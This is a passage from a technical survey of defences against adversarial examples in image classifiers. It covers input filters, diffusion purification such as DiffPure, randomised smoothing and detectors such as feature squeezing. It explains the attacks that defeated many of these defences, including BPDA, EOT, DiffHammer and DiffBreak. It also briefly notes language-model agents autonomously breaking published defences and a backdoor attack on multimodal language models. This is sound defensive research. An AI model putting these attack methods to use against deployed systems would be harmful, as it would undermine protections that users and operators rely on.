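Guo and colleagues mostly assumed a gray-box attacker, who has the network's design and weights but does not know that the system filters its inputs. They used four attacks, including the one-step gradient method of Goodfellow and colleagues and a repeated version of it. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, classified 76% of unaltered images correctly, and without a filter the attacks nearly always succeeded. Cropping raised accuracy under attack to 40–60%, and total variation minimisation and quilting raised it to 30–40%. Quilting worked almost as well against strong attacks as against weak ones, but it severely reduced accuracy on unaltered images.

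Part of the problem was that the network had not been trained on quilted images. Guo and colleagues therefore trained new networks on filtered images. When they reused adversarial images made for the original network, the quilting defence withstood 80–90% of the attacks. They then attacked the new networks directly, still without letting the attacker use the filter. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly, to the nearest whole number, when the Euclidean length of the attacker's change was about 6% of the image's. The last column gives results for an earlier network trained on one-step adversarial examples.

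| Attack | Cropping | Total variation | Quilting | One-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 66 | 70 | 80 |
| One-step gradient | 50 | 31 | 40 | 69 |
| Repeated gradient | 44 | 41 | 33 | 5 |
| DeepFool | 45 | 45 | 35 | 2 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 41 | 48 | 31 | 22 |

The filters did far better than the earlier network against every attack except the one that network had been trained on. Bit-depth reduction and JPEG were weak in this test. Guo and colleagues attributed the success of total variation minimisation and quilting to their random choices and to the difficulty of computing gradients through them. They expected these properties to hinder even an attacker who knew the filter. Although their introduction had criticised other defences for violating Kerckhoffs' principle, they left attacks designed against their own filters to future work.

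### The attacks of 2018

Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner carried out the missing test within months. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, they examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference. Seven relied on gradient masking. Six of those failed completely, and the attack on the seventh succeeded 45% of the time. The other two were forms of adversarial training, and their reported results held up.

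The filters of Guo and colleagues were among the six. At the smallest perturbation budget in the original paper, the best of them had kept accuracy above 60%. The new attack reduced accuracy with the strongest filter to 0%, and in every case made the network give the wrong label the attacker had chosen.

Bit-depth reduction shows why the original attacks had failed. Its output, plotted against its input, is a staircase. The gradient of the whole system is the network's gradient multiplied by the filter's slope, which is zero on the flat part of each stair, so PGD stalls. Over a longer distance, the staircase rises at the same rate as the straight line g(x) = x. *Backward pass differentiable approximation* (BPDA), the method of Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, computes the network's output with the real filter but computes the gradient with a smooth approximation, such as this line. Each step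 is slightly wrong, but the attack still makes progress over many steps. The attack that later cancelled MeanSparse's gain used the same idea.

Random filters require a different attack, because the gradient for one random crop shows how to fool the network on that crop, and the system will use another next time. *Expectation over transformation* (EOT) averages the gradient over many random draws to find a change that works on most of them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used it against a defence that randomly resizes each image and pads its edges. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) notes that this defence had come second in a 2017 competition. Its designers' best attack left accuracy at 32.8%, and they considered an attack over many more random patterns computationally impossible. But there are only about 12,500 combinations of size and position,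 and EOT needs to average over only a sample of them. It reduced accuracy to 0% at 8/255, even when an image counted as broken only if the network got it wrong ten times out of ten. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) reports that random filters also stopped helping a network that labels every pixel of a picture once the attacker averaged over ten draws.

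Masked gradients can also make adversarial training less effective. One of the nine defences, thermometer encoding, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported robust accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10. Under BPDA this fell to 30%, below the roughly 50% of adversarial training alone. The attack used during training had been too weak, so the network learned to resist only weak attacks.

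### Why more randomness does not rescue the idea

Making the filter more random has limited benefit. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) found in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* that most published random filters had so little randomness that ordinary PGD defeated them without averaging. They also found that the better a network copes with the random changes, the less those changes protect it.

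CleverHans' *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* (2022), a blog post about this work, illustrates the trade-off with a classifier that labels a number x by its sign. The defence adds a random number centred on 1 to x, which hinders the attacker but also makes the classifier wrong about many unaltered inputs. The defender then retrains the classifier, which learns to subtract 1, and takes a majority vote over many random draws. The vote cancels the remaining randomness, so the system again labels x by its sign and is exactly as robust as it was without the defence. Retraining and voting do not cancel the effects of real image filters so completely, but Guo and colleagues used similar steps when they retrained on filtered images and averaged predictions over crops.

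### Filters that barely change a clean image

BPDA works only as well as its approximation. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* identifies poor approximation as a problem in how the Barrage of Random Transforms defence was tested. The defence's designers had reported a robust accuracy 24 times that of adversarial training, which they measured with an attack that approximated the gradients of many filters.

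Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, offer an explanation for why some filters are easy to approximate. They mapped how several defences changed a clean photograph. Local averaging, Gaussian blur and JPEG left it close to the original, so g(x) ≈ x and the straight-line approximation is good. Defences that rebuild the image with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, changed it much more, so the approximation is poor.

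Their attack results mostly fit this explanation. At 4/255, BPDA with averaging fooled the classifier on 77.6% of images protected by the averaging filter, 81.8% with the blur and 54.2% with JPEG, but on only 15.8% with each of two diffusion defences. However, a third diffusion defence failed on 64.0%, more often than JPEG. The comparison is also indirect, because Wang and colleagues prepared all the images against one substitute defence and then tried them on the others. When they attacked the averaging filter and the blur directly, using the filters' own gradients, they succeeded every time.

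An existing network classifies filtered images most accurately when they resemble its training images, but if a filter achieves this by changing images only slightly, an attacker can easily approximate it. Quilting changes images more, and it greatly reduced accuracy on clean images until Guo and colleagues retrained the network.

### Compressors that invent realistic detail

A filter might escape the dilemma by changing an image substantially while keeping it natural-looking. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested this with neural networks that compress and reconstruct images. Some of these compressors are designed only to keep the output close to the original. Others are also designed for realism, meaning that their outputs, as a group, should resemble real photographs. If a realistic compressor loses the exact texture of a tree's leaves, it fills in plausible new texture,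 which may cover up an attacker's changes.

The compressor CRDR has an adjustable realism setting. With CRDR in front of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, raising the setting from low to high increased clean accuracy from 46.0% to 61.7%, and accuracy under the strongest of several adaptive attacks at 4/255 from 16.3% to 34.5%. The higher clean accuracy explains only part of the gain under attack, because the classifier kept 56% of its clean accuracy at the high setting and 35% at the low one. With JPEG, accuracy fell from 70.3% to 5.2%. The straight-line approximation also worked much less well against CRDR at the high setting, leaving accuracy at 56.4%, compared with 18.7% for JPEG. This agrees with the explanation Wang and colleagues gave a year later.

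Most of these attacks were short, however. When PGD ran for 400 steps instead of ten, accuracy fell to 19.2% at the high realism setting and 7.7% at the low setting. Realism still helped, but 19.2% is far below the 59.56% that the adversarially trained Swin-L scored under AutoAttack at the same budget.

Räber and colleagues argue that realism does not work by masking gradients. As evidence, they measured how much the loss varies around an attacked image. The variation was about the same at both realism settings, and roughly six times that of the classifier alone. So realism does not seem to add masking, but some is present at both settings, and a better attack might get around it.

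The same study contains two clear cases of masking. With an older compressor, Hyperprior, accuracy stayed at 78.8% under an attack that used the compressor's true gradients, but fell to 48.8% when the attacker did not know about the compressor. Extra knowledge should never make an attack weaker, and *Obfuscated Gradients* lists this pattern among the signs of masking. When Räber and colleagues trained a second network to imitate Hyperprior and used its gradients, accuracy fell to 1.0%. The second case corrects an earlier paper by the same group, which had recommended compressing an image repeatedly. With fifty rounds of JPEG, accuracy appeared to hold at 67.9% for perturbations of up to 8/255, but an attack that used the gradients of a single round reduced it to 7.1%.

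The study did not test compressors based on diffusion models, which produce the most realistic images, because attacking them would have taken too much computation. It also did not repeat its experiments with different random seeds, and all its adaptive attacks used PGD. The evidence in favour of realism is therefore a consistent difference between compressors under one family of attacks.

### Where filtering is still useful

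JPEG compression takes little compute and needs no training. Even CRDR added only 1.5 seconds per 100 images to the classifier's 0.5 seconds. The loss of accuracy on clean images is a bigger drawback. In one of Räber and colleagues' tests, a single round of JPEG lowered it from 80.6% to 71.5%.

Filters can also stop attackers who do not expect them, though how well depends on the classifier. In the same study, JPEG kept ResNet-50's accuracy at 60.8% against such an attacker at 8/255, but the accuracy of a vision transformer, another common type of image network, fell from 74.8% to 15.3%. In *GapAttack* (2026), JPEG at quality 75 substantially reduced the success of attacks on ImageBind, a model that relates images to text and sound. *DRIFT* (2026) tested JPEG on robot-control models attacked with a visible patch in the camera's view. At quality 50, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when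 the attacker ignored the compression and 28.7% of the time when the attacker allowed for it, still much less often than without JPEG.

Filtering and compression often work less well against attackers who know about them. *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports attack success rates of 82.5–93.0% against JPEG, 97–98% against blur and about 99% against bit-depth reduction when the attacker accounted for the filter. That attacker had also planted a backdoor in the model beforehand, which an ordinary attacker could not do.

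Compression can remove an attacker's change only if it is applied after that change. Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026), in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, attacked images that were already compressed. On CIFAR-100, a one-step attack left a small network with 23.4% accuracy on ordinary images and 8.5% on compressed ones, at a similar level of visible distortion. They explain that compression discards information and moves an image closer to the decision boundary. A service that compresses uploads and then lets someone alter the stored copies could therefore be more vulnerable than one that does not compress them.

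*Shield* (2018), an early proposal for using JPEG compression, recommended it as one layer among several defences. Compression can reduce the accuracy of adversarially trained networks, even though the two defences seem a natural combination. When Räber and colleagues put the CRDR compressor in front of eleven of the most robust ImageNet networks on RobustBench, accuracy fell for all eleven, with and without an attack. The accuracy of one Swin-L fell from 61.9% to 57.0% under PGD at 4/255. The compressor may have removed details that these networks relied on.

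A filter's value against uninformed attackers also depends on how much work they must do to become informed. Adapting an attack used to require an expert, but in *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini et al. found that language-model agents could break 37% of a set of real published defences on their own. The strongest single model they name, Claude Opus 4, broke 30%, and much more capable models have come out since.

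## Cleaning inputs with diffusion models, and voting over noisy copies

Ordinary filters either change a clean image so little that an attacker can easily approximate them, or so much that the classifier becomes less accurate. Diffusion models seemed to avoid this problem because they can alter an image heavily and still return a natural-looking picture. Researchers train one by adding random noise to photographs, in amounts from slight to overwhelming, and teaching a network to estimate the original photograph. The trained model can turn pure noise into a new picture by removing a little noise at a time.

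In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) used the last part of this process to clean images before classification. They called the method DiffPure. A 2026 survey, *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, still treats it as the standard diffusion-based defence for images.

### How DiffPure cleans an image

DiffPure begins by adding noise to the image it receives:

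x(t) = √α(t) · x_adv + √(1 − α(t)) · z

Here x_adv is the attacked image, z is random noise with a standard deviation of 1 for each pixel value, and t sets the noise level on a scale from 0 to 1. α(t) starts at 1, where the image is unchanged, and falls towards 0, where only noise remains. If α is 0.9 and pixel values run from −1 to 1, the formula multiplies the image by 0.95 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.32. After undoing the scaling of the image, that standard deviation is about 42 brightness levels out of 255, whereas an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can change each value by at most 8 levels.

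The diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps. At each step, a network estimates which direction leads to a more plausible image, and the process moves the image slightly in that direction and adds a little fresh noise. An ordinary classifier labels the result. Neither network trains on adversarial examples, so the same purifier works with any classifier and does not depend on a particular attack.

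Too little noise leaves the attacker's changes in place, while too much also removes the object, and the model fills in a plausible picture of something else. Nie and colleagues proved that as the noise level t grows, noisy attacked images and noisy clean images become more alike as groups, but the upper limit on the distance between the cleaned image and the original also grows. On CIFAR-10, raising t from 0.075 to 0.1 lowered clean accuracy from 91.03% to 89.02% but raised accuracy under a BPDA attack, averaged over random draws, from 77.43% to 81.40%. The best t for small spatial distortions of the image was 0.15, twice the best level for ℓ∞ changes.

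DiffPure reportedly classified 70.64% of 512 CIFAR-10 images correctly under AutoAttack at 8/255, 5.44 points more than the best adversarially trained network of the same size trained without extra data. It also seemed to protect against other kinds of change, which are the main weakness of adversarial training. An adversarially trained network scored 49.0% against the ℓ∞ attacks it had trained on, 19.2% against ℓ2 attacks and 4.8% against spatial distortions. DiffPure, with the same type of classifier, scored 70.0%, 70.9% and 55.0%.

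When Nie and colleagues removed the randomness from the denoising steps, clean accuracy rose slightly, to 90.79%, but robust accuracy fell to 39.86%. They concluded that randomness strengthens the defence, but it could equally have been weakening their attack.

### How the estimate fell

A strong attack on DiffPure needs the gradient of the loss through the whole denoising process, but storing every intermediate result takes a lot of memory. Nie and colleagues saved memory with the adjoint method, which approximates the gradient by solving a second equation. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questioned this test and found that plain PGD was more effective than AutoAttack against such purifiers. *DiffAttack* (2023) computed the gradient in segments and added a loss term that pushes the intermediate images off course. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes a rival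 purifier, built another adaptive attack that lowered one of DiffPure's robust accuracy figures to 45.83%, compared with 71.29% in the original paper and 51.13% in *Robust Evaluation*.

Two later studies, *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) and *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024, which appeared at NeurIPS in 2025), also changed how the test counts a success. The table gives all the estimates for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. A draw is one random run of the purifier.

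| Evaluation | Who ran it | Scoring | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | designers of DiffPure | one draw | 70.64% |
| *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* | designers of another purifier | one draw | 46.84% |
| *DiffAttack* | designers of the attack | one draw | 46.88% |
| *ADBM* | designers of another purifier | one draw | 45.83% |
| Wang, Fu and colleagues | designers of the attack | average of ten draws | 42.54% |
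| Wang, Fu and colleagues | designers of the attack | all ten draws correct | 22.66% |
| Kassis and colleagues | designers of the attack | all ten draws correct | 17.19% |
| Kassis and colleagues | designers of the attack | majority of ten draws | 39.45% |

Everyone after Nie and colleagues was promoting an attack or a rival defence, so they had a reason to want a low figure. This matters less than a motive to report a high figure would, because anyone can check a successful attack by running its altered images through the defence. Each test used only a few hundred images, and the classifier was not always the same, so differences of two or three points mean little. The fall from about 70% to about 46% is well established, because three teams found it with different attacks and without changing the scoring.

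### Resubmitting the same image

A random defence may give different answers to the same image. Wang, Fu and colleagues point out that if an altered image fools the system with probability p on each try, the chance that at least one of M tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^M. If p is 0.2, the image has an 89% chance of succeeding within ten tries, but a test that tries it only once would count it as correctly classified 80% of the time.

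This was common in the DiffHammer tests, where the attack on DiffPure succeeded on some draws but not on others for 46.3% of the images. Whether that matters depends on the use. Someone trying to get past a face-recognition login needs only one success, though the system may block them after a few failures. Kassis and colleagues add that a spam filter usually has no limit on failed attempts.

DiffHammer also changed the attack. The usual attack on random defences, EOT, averages the gradient over many draws. If half the draws would fail when a pixel gets brighter and the other half when it gets darker, the gradients cancel and the attack makes no progress. Wang, Fu and colleagues therefore gave more weight to draws that the same change could fool. At 8/255, PGD with ordinary averaging left DiffPure with 52.73% accuracy on the average draw, and their attack left it with 42.54%.

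Even on unaltered images, DiffPure's accuracy fell from an average of 90.98% per draw to 76.56% when all ten draws had to be correct, so 76.56% is the right baseline for the 22.66% accuracy under attack.

Nie and colleagues also reported that DiffPure improved networks that were already adversarially trained. In the DiffHammer tests, it mostly made them less robust. One such network's robust accuracy fell from 60.0% alone to between 51.8% and 53.7% behind DiffPure, depending on the attack, and to about 35% when all ten draws had to be right.

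### What DiffBreak corrected

Kassis and colleagues attribute DiffPure's earlier scores to faulty gradients and to scoring a random defence on a single draw. Attackers save memory by storing only the image after each denoising step and repeating the network's calculations from these images when they work backwards through the purifier. In earlier code for this, Kassis and colleagues found several errors:

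- Rounding made the backward calculation use slightly different noise levels from the forward one.
- Many attacks averaged over too few draws, which left the gradient very noisy.
- Some purifiers steer the denoising by comparing each intermediate image with the input, and the code ignored the gradient that passes through this comparison.

The effect of the corrections is clearest where the attack and the scoring stayed the same. With ten draws, DiffHammer's own attack originally reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 22.66%, and with corrected gradients it reduced it to 10.16%. The standard attack, AutoAttack, reduced it to 17.19%. Kassis and colleagues attribute the difference between 10.16% and 17.19% to chance, but 26 correct images out of 256 against 44 is a larger gap than chance would usually produce.

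With corrected gradients, only ten attack steps and one draw per image, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 48.05%, close to the 2023 estimates. Much of the further drop to 17.19% therefore comes from the stricter scoring and the longer attack. The stricter test made ten new draws at every attack step and stopped at the first error, so an image could face up to 1,000 draws over 100 steps. In a different test, with a smaller classifier and a shorter attack, Kassis and colleagues made 20 draws of the final image only, and 30.86% of the images were classified correctly on all 20. Kassis acknowledges in a presentation of the work that scoring by the worst draw understates robustness, just as scoring by a single draw overstates it.

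Kassis and colleagues also argue that purification fails for a more basic reason: the denoiser is itself a neural network, and its output depends on its input. They prove that an attack using exact gradients optimises the whole denoising path and steers the model towards images that the classifier gets wrong. This contradicts the earlier reasoning of purification's defenders, who held that an attacker's changes could not survive because a diffusion model can only produce natural images. The theorem does not guarantee that the attack succeeds, and the same attack did much less well against a version of DiffPure that takes a vote.

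### Voting over ten purified copies

As a fix, Kassis and colleagues propose purifying each image several times and taking a vote over the classifier's predictions, so that one unlucky draw doesn't decide the result. With ten copies, DiffPure's robust accuracy rose from 17.19% to 39.45%, and its clean accuracy was 91.02%. A guided version called GDMP rose from 7.03% to 16.8%. On ImageNet at 4/255, voting raised DiffPure from 12.11% to 29.69% with one classifier and from 21.09% to 32.81% with another.

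The 39.45% is not far below the estimates for a single draw, so the vote mainly removes the attacker's gain from retrying. It does little for an image that fools most draws, much as voting among hardware copies does little when every copy suffers the same fault. Voting also takes ten purifications per image, and Nie and colleagues already considered one too slow for real-time use. The result is slightly worse than the 44.04% that RobustBench lists for the adversarially trained network of 2018, which needs a single pass and no purifier.

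A weak attack would have hidden this. DiffPure with voting appeared to keep 72.27% accuracy under BPDA, which treats the purifier as leaving the image unchanged.

### An attack with a perceptual limit

Kassis and colleagues also report robust accuracies close to zero, but for an attack that limits a score called LPIPS instead of setting a limit ε on the change to each pixel. LPIPS compares how a trained network responds to two images to estimate how different they look to a person. The attacker may change pixel values by more than eight levels as long as this score stays below 0.05.

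The attack makes smooth changes that extend over neighbouring pixels, which DiffPure's noise hides less well than fine speckle. Voting did not help. With 128 purified copies per CIFAR-10 image, DiffPure's accuracy under attack was 2.73% with one classifier and 3.13% with another. With three ImageNet classifiers, it was 0%.

These figures are not directly comparable with the series from 70.64% to 17.19%, because the attacker faces a different constraint. They do weaken the claim that purification protects against unforeseen kinds of change, which had been its main advantage over adversarial training. Kassis and colleagues based their claim that the changes are imperceptible on the 0.05 threshold, which they took from earlier work without running their own study with human viewers.

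### How much of the protection is randomness

Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, separated the effect of random draws from that of denoising. They ran a DiffPure-type purifier on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, first with fresh random numbers at every use and then with the same fixed numbers during attack and test. With fresh numbers, robust accuracy was 71.9% under PGD and 59.3% when PGD averaged over draws. With fixed numbers, it was 23.7%. On ImageNet at 4/255, the corresponding figures under BPDA were 63.7%, 59.0% and 29.5%.

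Averaging recovers only part of the difference because changes optimised for different draws have little in common. Liu and Wei found a correlation of 0.08 between two such changes, where 1 would mean the same direction. Averaging over draws raised the correlation with the best attack on a given draw to only 0.17.

The 23.7% measures what the denoising contributes without help from randomness. It is not an estimate for a system in use, because the fixed-number test gives the attacker random numbers that a real defence would keep secret. The rest of the protection depends on how many draws the attacker gets, which is why allowing ten tries weakens the defence so much.

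Denoising does not work by restoring the original picture. Liu and Wei found that purification moved attacked CIFAR-10 images further from the clean ones, increasing the ℓ2 distance from 1.08 to 3.64. Wang and colleagues likewise found that purification rarely reverses an attacker's changes and more often smooths them into a consistent direction.

With the random numbers fixed, the purifier pulls similar images together. A cloud of slightly altered versions of one image shrank from a radius of 1.00 to 0.24, so an attacker's change had less effect on what the classifier received. Stronger noise compressed the cloud more and gave more protection, with robust accuracy rising from 1.0% at a noise setting of 20 steps to 8.6% at 50 and 35.3% at 150. With fresh random numbers on each run, the same cloud spread to a radius of 3.28, because each draw moved the image to a different place.

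### Purifiers designed after these attacks

Newer purifiers adjust the image repeatedly instead of adding noise once and removing it. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, make each adjustment from two or three denoised versions of the current image. In the two-version form, they add a little noise and denoise to get a fine estimate, u_f, and add more noise and denoise to get a coarse estimate, u_c. The coarse estimate contains less of the attacker's change but has also lost detail. They combine the two into a target,

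target = u_c + γ(u_f − u_c)

and move the image towards it. If a pixel value is 100 in the coarse estimate and 110 in the fine one, γ = 1.5 gives 115. The method therefore goes past the fine estimate, which exaggerates the detail that the coarse one lost. The choice of γ matters a great deal. Robust accuracy was 87.04% at γ = 1.5 and 55.79% at γ = 3.

In the main test on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the three-version form reached 88.57% robust accuracy and 93.45% clean accuracy. That robust accuracy would beat the RobustBench record of 73.71% by almost 15 points if it held up, but the attack ran for only 20 steps and used a one-step approximation of the gradient through the repeated adjustments. Wesego and Rooshenas then ran AutoAttack on 128 images with gradients through the full process. In that test, the two-version form scored 71.09% and an older purifier, Score-Opt-O, scored 74.22%.

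TARO's ℓ2 results also suggest that the main test missed errors. The other defences listed for both measures did better at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 than at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. DiffPure, for example, scored 82.11% under ℓ2 and 51.25% under ℓ∞. The two-version form of TARO did worse under ℓ2, scoring 69.21% compared with 88.27% under ℓ∞. This is unusual but not contradictory, because the two sets of allowed changes overlap without either containing the other. Adding a term that penalises disagreement between the denoised versions raised the ℓ2 figure to 88.99%.

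The strongest results come from combining TARO with AAOpt, an earlier method by Wesego and Rooshenas. AAOpt adds a model of attackers' typical changes, trained on adversarial examples, so the combination is less independent of particular attacks than purification usually is. The combination scored 87.50% in the stricter AutoAttack test, compared with 85.54% for AAOpt alone. Against DiffBreak's low-frequency attack, the combination scored 90.10% over three trials of 64 images each, while a version of DiffPure scored 0%.

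Wesego and Rooshenas ran all of these tests themselves. They handled gradients more carefully than Nie and colleagues did in 2022, and removing a step that could have blocked the gradient changed their main result by less than two points. But DiffPure also did well against its designers' own adaptive attack, then lost 24 points in the first outside evaluations. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) observes that the competitive entries on RobustBench all rely on adversarial training. Diffusion models have so far contributed more to that leaderboard by generating training images than by purifying inputs.

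### Randomised smoothing

Another way to use noise and voting comes with a proof. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier f and define a new one, g. For an image x, g returns the class that f is most likely to choose after the addition of random noise:

g(x) = the class c that maximises P( f(x + z) = c ), with z drawn from N(0, σ²I)

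The noise is Gaussian and independent in every pixel value, with standard deviation σ. Suppose f chooses class A with probability at least p_A, and every other class with probability at most p_B, where p_A is at least p_B. The theorem then states that g(x + δ) = A for every change δ with an ℓ2 length below

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Suppose σ = 0.5, pixel values range from 0 to 1, and f labels at least 90% of noisy copies "cat" and at most 10% anything else. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. No attack can alter the answer with a change shorter than 0.64. An attacker could change one pixel value by 163 brightness levels, or 100 values by 16 levels each, and g would still output "cat".

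The proof is based on the worst classifier consistent with the vote. With two classes, this classifier's decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to the attacker's change. If the attacker moves the image a distance d towards the boundary, the share of noisy copies labelled "cat" falls to Φ(1.28 − d/0.5). At d = 0.4 it is 68%, and at d = 0.64 it reaches 50%, where the majority can change. Real networks are rarely this unfavourable, so g may resist larger changes. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the vote shares alone cannot support a guarantee beyond R, because for any longer change, some classifier with the same vote shares would give a different answer.

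DiffBreak's majority vote looks similar but has no certificate. Attacks on DiffPure give only an upper bound on its robust accuracy, whereas a certificate gives a lower bound that holds against any later attack that keeps its change to the input within the certified radius.

### What a certificate costs and covers

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it by running f on many noisy copies. The theorem's guarantee then holds at a chosen level of confidence. At 99.9% confidence, 100 unanimous votes establish only that p_A is at least 93.3%, which gives a radius of 0.75 at σ = 0.5. With 10,000 unanimous votes, which take a hundred times as much computation, p_A is at least 99.93% and the radius roughly doubles to 1.60. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) used 10,000 copies for each certificate and 100 for an ordinary prediction.

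Certified accuracy is the share of test images that g classifies correctly with a radius at least as large as the one stated. Cohen and colleagues reported these results on ImageNet, choosing the best noise level for each radius:

| ℓ2 radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Clean accuracy | 67% | 57% | 57% | 44% |
| Noise σ | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

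More noise allows larger certified radii but hides more of the image. Diffusion models have eased this trade-off, because one denoising step before the classifier restores much of what the noise hid. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) used this method to certify 71% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5. The denoiser does not have to be tested with gradient-based attacks here, because the theorem holds for any f, including a purifier and classifier combined.

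More recent gains have been moderate. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trained the classifier to handle the denoiser's mistakes, which raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.7 percentage points at radius 0.75 and 3.8 at radius 1.0. Sun and colleagues choose the noise level, σ, separately for each image. The theorem requires σ to be constant throughout the certified region, so they use a second smoothed network to pick σ and certify that the choice stays the same for nearby inputs. The final radius is the smaller of the two networks' certified radii. On CIFAR-10, this gave relative improvements over earlier methods of the same kind of 15.6% at radius 0.5 and 20.0% at radius 0.75, and required about 60% more computation per prediction.

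The certified region is an ℓ2 ball, so a change spread evenly over a large image can move each value only slightly. In a 224-by-224 image, which has 150,528 values, such a change of ℓ2 length 0.5 moves each value by a third of one brightness level. The usual ℓ∞ budget on ImageNet lets every value move by four levels, which can add up to an ℓ2 length of 6.1, twice the largest radius in the table. On CIFAR-10, the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74. Certificates at radius 0.5 or 1.0 therefore do not cover the attacks used to test DiffPure and TARO.

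Small rotations, stickers and DiffBreak's smooth perceptual changes can also change an input by much more than the certified radius. Kassis and colleagues exclude certified defences from their tests for this reason, and because the sampling takes so much computation. A certificate also assumes that f stays the same, but a bit flip in the weights changes f, so the earlier vote counts no longer apply.

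## Detecting and rejecting adversarial inputs

The defences described so far try to label every image correctly, including images that an attacker has altered. A detector lets the system refuse to answer instead. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) gives the example of a drone that returns to base when it detects a manipulated image. An online service could also block the sender after a failed attempt, perhaps before another succeeds. These detectors examine only the input and the activations it produces, so detecting altered weights requires separate checks.

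### Counting false alarms and missed attacks

Most detectors compute a suspicion score for each input and reject inputs that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces missed attacks (adversarial examples that are accepted) but causes more false alarms (unaltered inputs that are rejected).

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, advise researchers to report the rates of both missed attacks and false alarms, because a useful detector and a useless one can have the same accuracy. False alarms matter a great deal when attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives a million images, of which 1,000 are adversarial, and its detector catches 85% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It will reject 850 adversarial images and 49,950 ordinary ones, so fewer than 2% of the images it rejects will be adversarial.

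Robust accuracy needs a new definition when a detector can reject inputs. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) calls a detector robust on an image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε. Without the requirement to label x correctly, a detector could score 100% by rejecting everything.

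### Three kinds of detector

A defender can train a second classifier to tell ordinary images from adversarial ones. The defender makes an adversarial version of each training image, then trains the second classifier on both versions. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt a detector of this kind for MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, and it caught 98% of new adversarial examples from an attacker who did not know about the detector.

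Other detectors apply a statistical test. Kernel density estimation, for example, checks whether an image's activations resemble those of the class the network has assigned to it:

density(x) = average over s of exp( −‖a(x) − a(s)‖² / σ² )

Here a(x) is the list of activations in the last hidden layer, s runs over the training images of the assigned class, and σ sets how quickly the similarity falls with distance. With σ = 1, an image at distance 0.5 from every training image has a density of 0.78, and one at distance 2 has a density of 0.02. The detector rejects images with a low density.

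Feature squeezing compares the network's predictions before and after filtering. Xu and colleagues reasoned that a filter should hardly change the prediction for an ordinary image but often changes it for an adversarial one. Their score is

score(x) = max over i of ‖p(x) − p(gᵢ(x))‖₁

where p(x) is the list of class probabilities and each gᵢ is a filter. The ℓ1 distance adds up the differences between the two lists and can range from 0 to 2. If the network gives an image a 90% probability of "cat" and 10% of "dog", but 20% and 80% after smoothing, the score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. The threshold for CIFAR-10 was 1.14, so the detector would reject this image.

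For CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues used three filters. The first reduced the colour depth to five bits, the second replaced each pixel with the median of a 2-by-2 neighbourhood, and the third averaged similar patches from different parts of the image. The classifier runs four times per image, once on the original and once on each filtered version. They set the threshold using only ordinary images, so that no more than 5% of them would exceed it. The method doesn't require training another network.

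Across eleven attacks not designed to evade it, feature squeezing detected 98.2% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST, 84.5% on CIFAR-10 and 85.9% on ImageNet. The false-alarm rates were 4.0%, 4.9% and 8.3%, respectively. But on CIFAR-10, it detected only 20.8% of the images from the simple one-step gradient attack. Xu and colleagues suspected that this attack makes larger changes than their filters can remove.

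### Feature squeezing against an informed attacker

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested an early version of feature squeezing against an attacker who knew about it. The attacker looked for images that fooled the classifier and also produced similar predictions before and after filtering, and succeeded for every MNIST and CIFAR-10 image tried. The average change on CIFAR-10 had an ℓ2 length of 0.60, compared with about 0.21 without a defence, but was still too small to see. The altered images had an average suspicion score of 0.168, lower than the 0.225 of the originals, so a stricter threshold would have rejected many ordinary images too.

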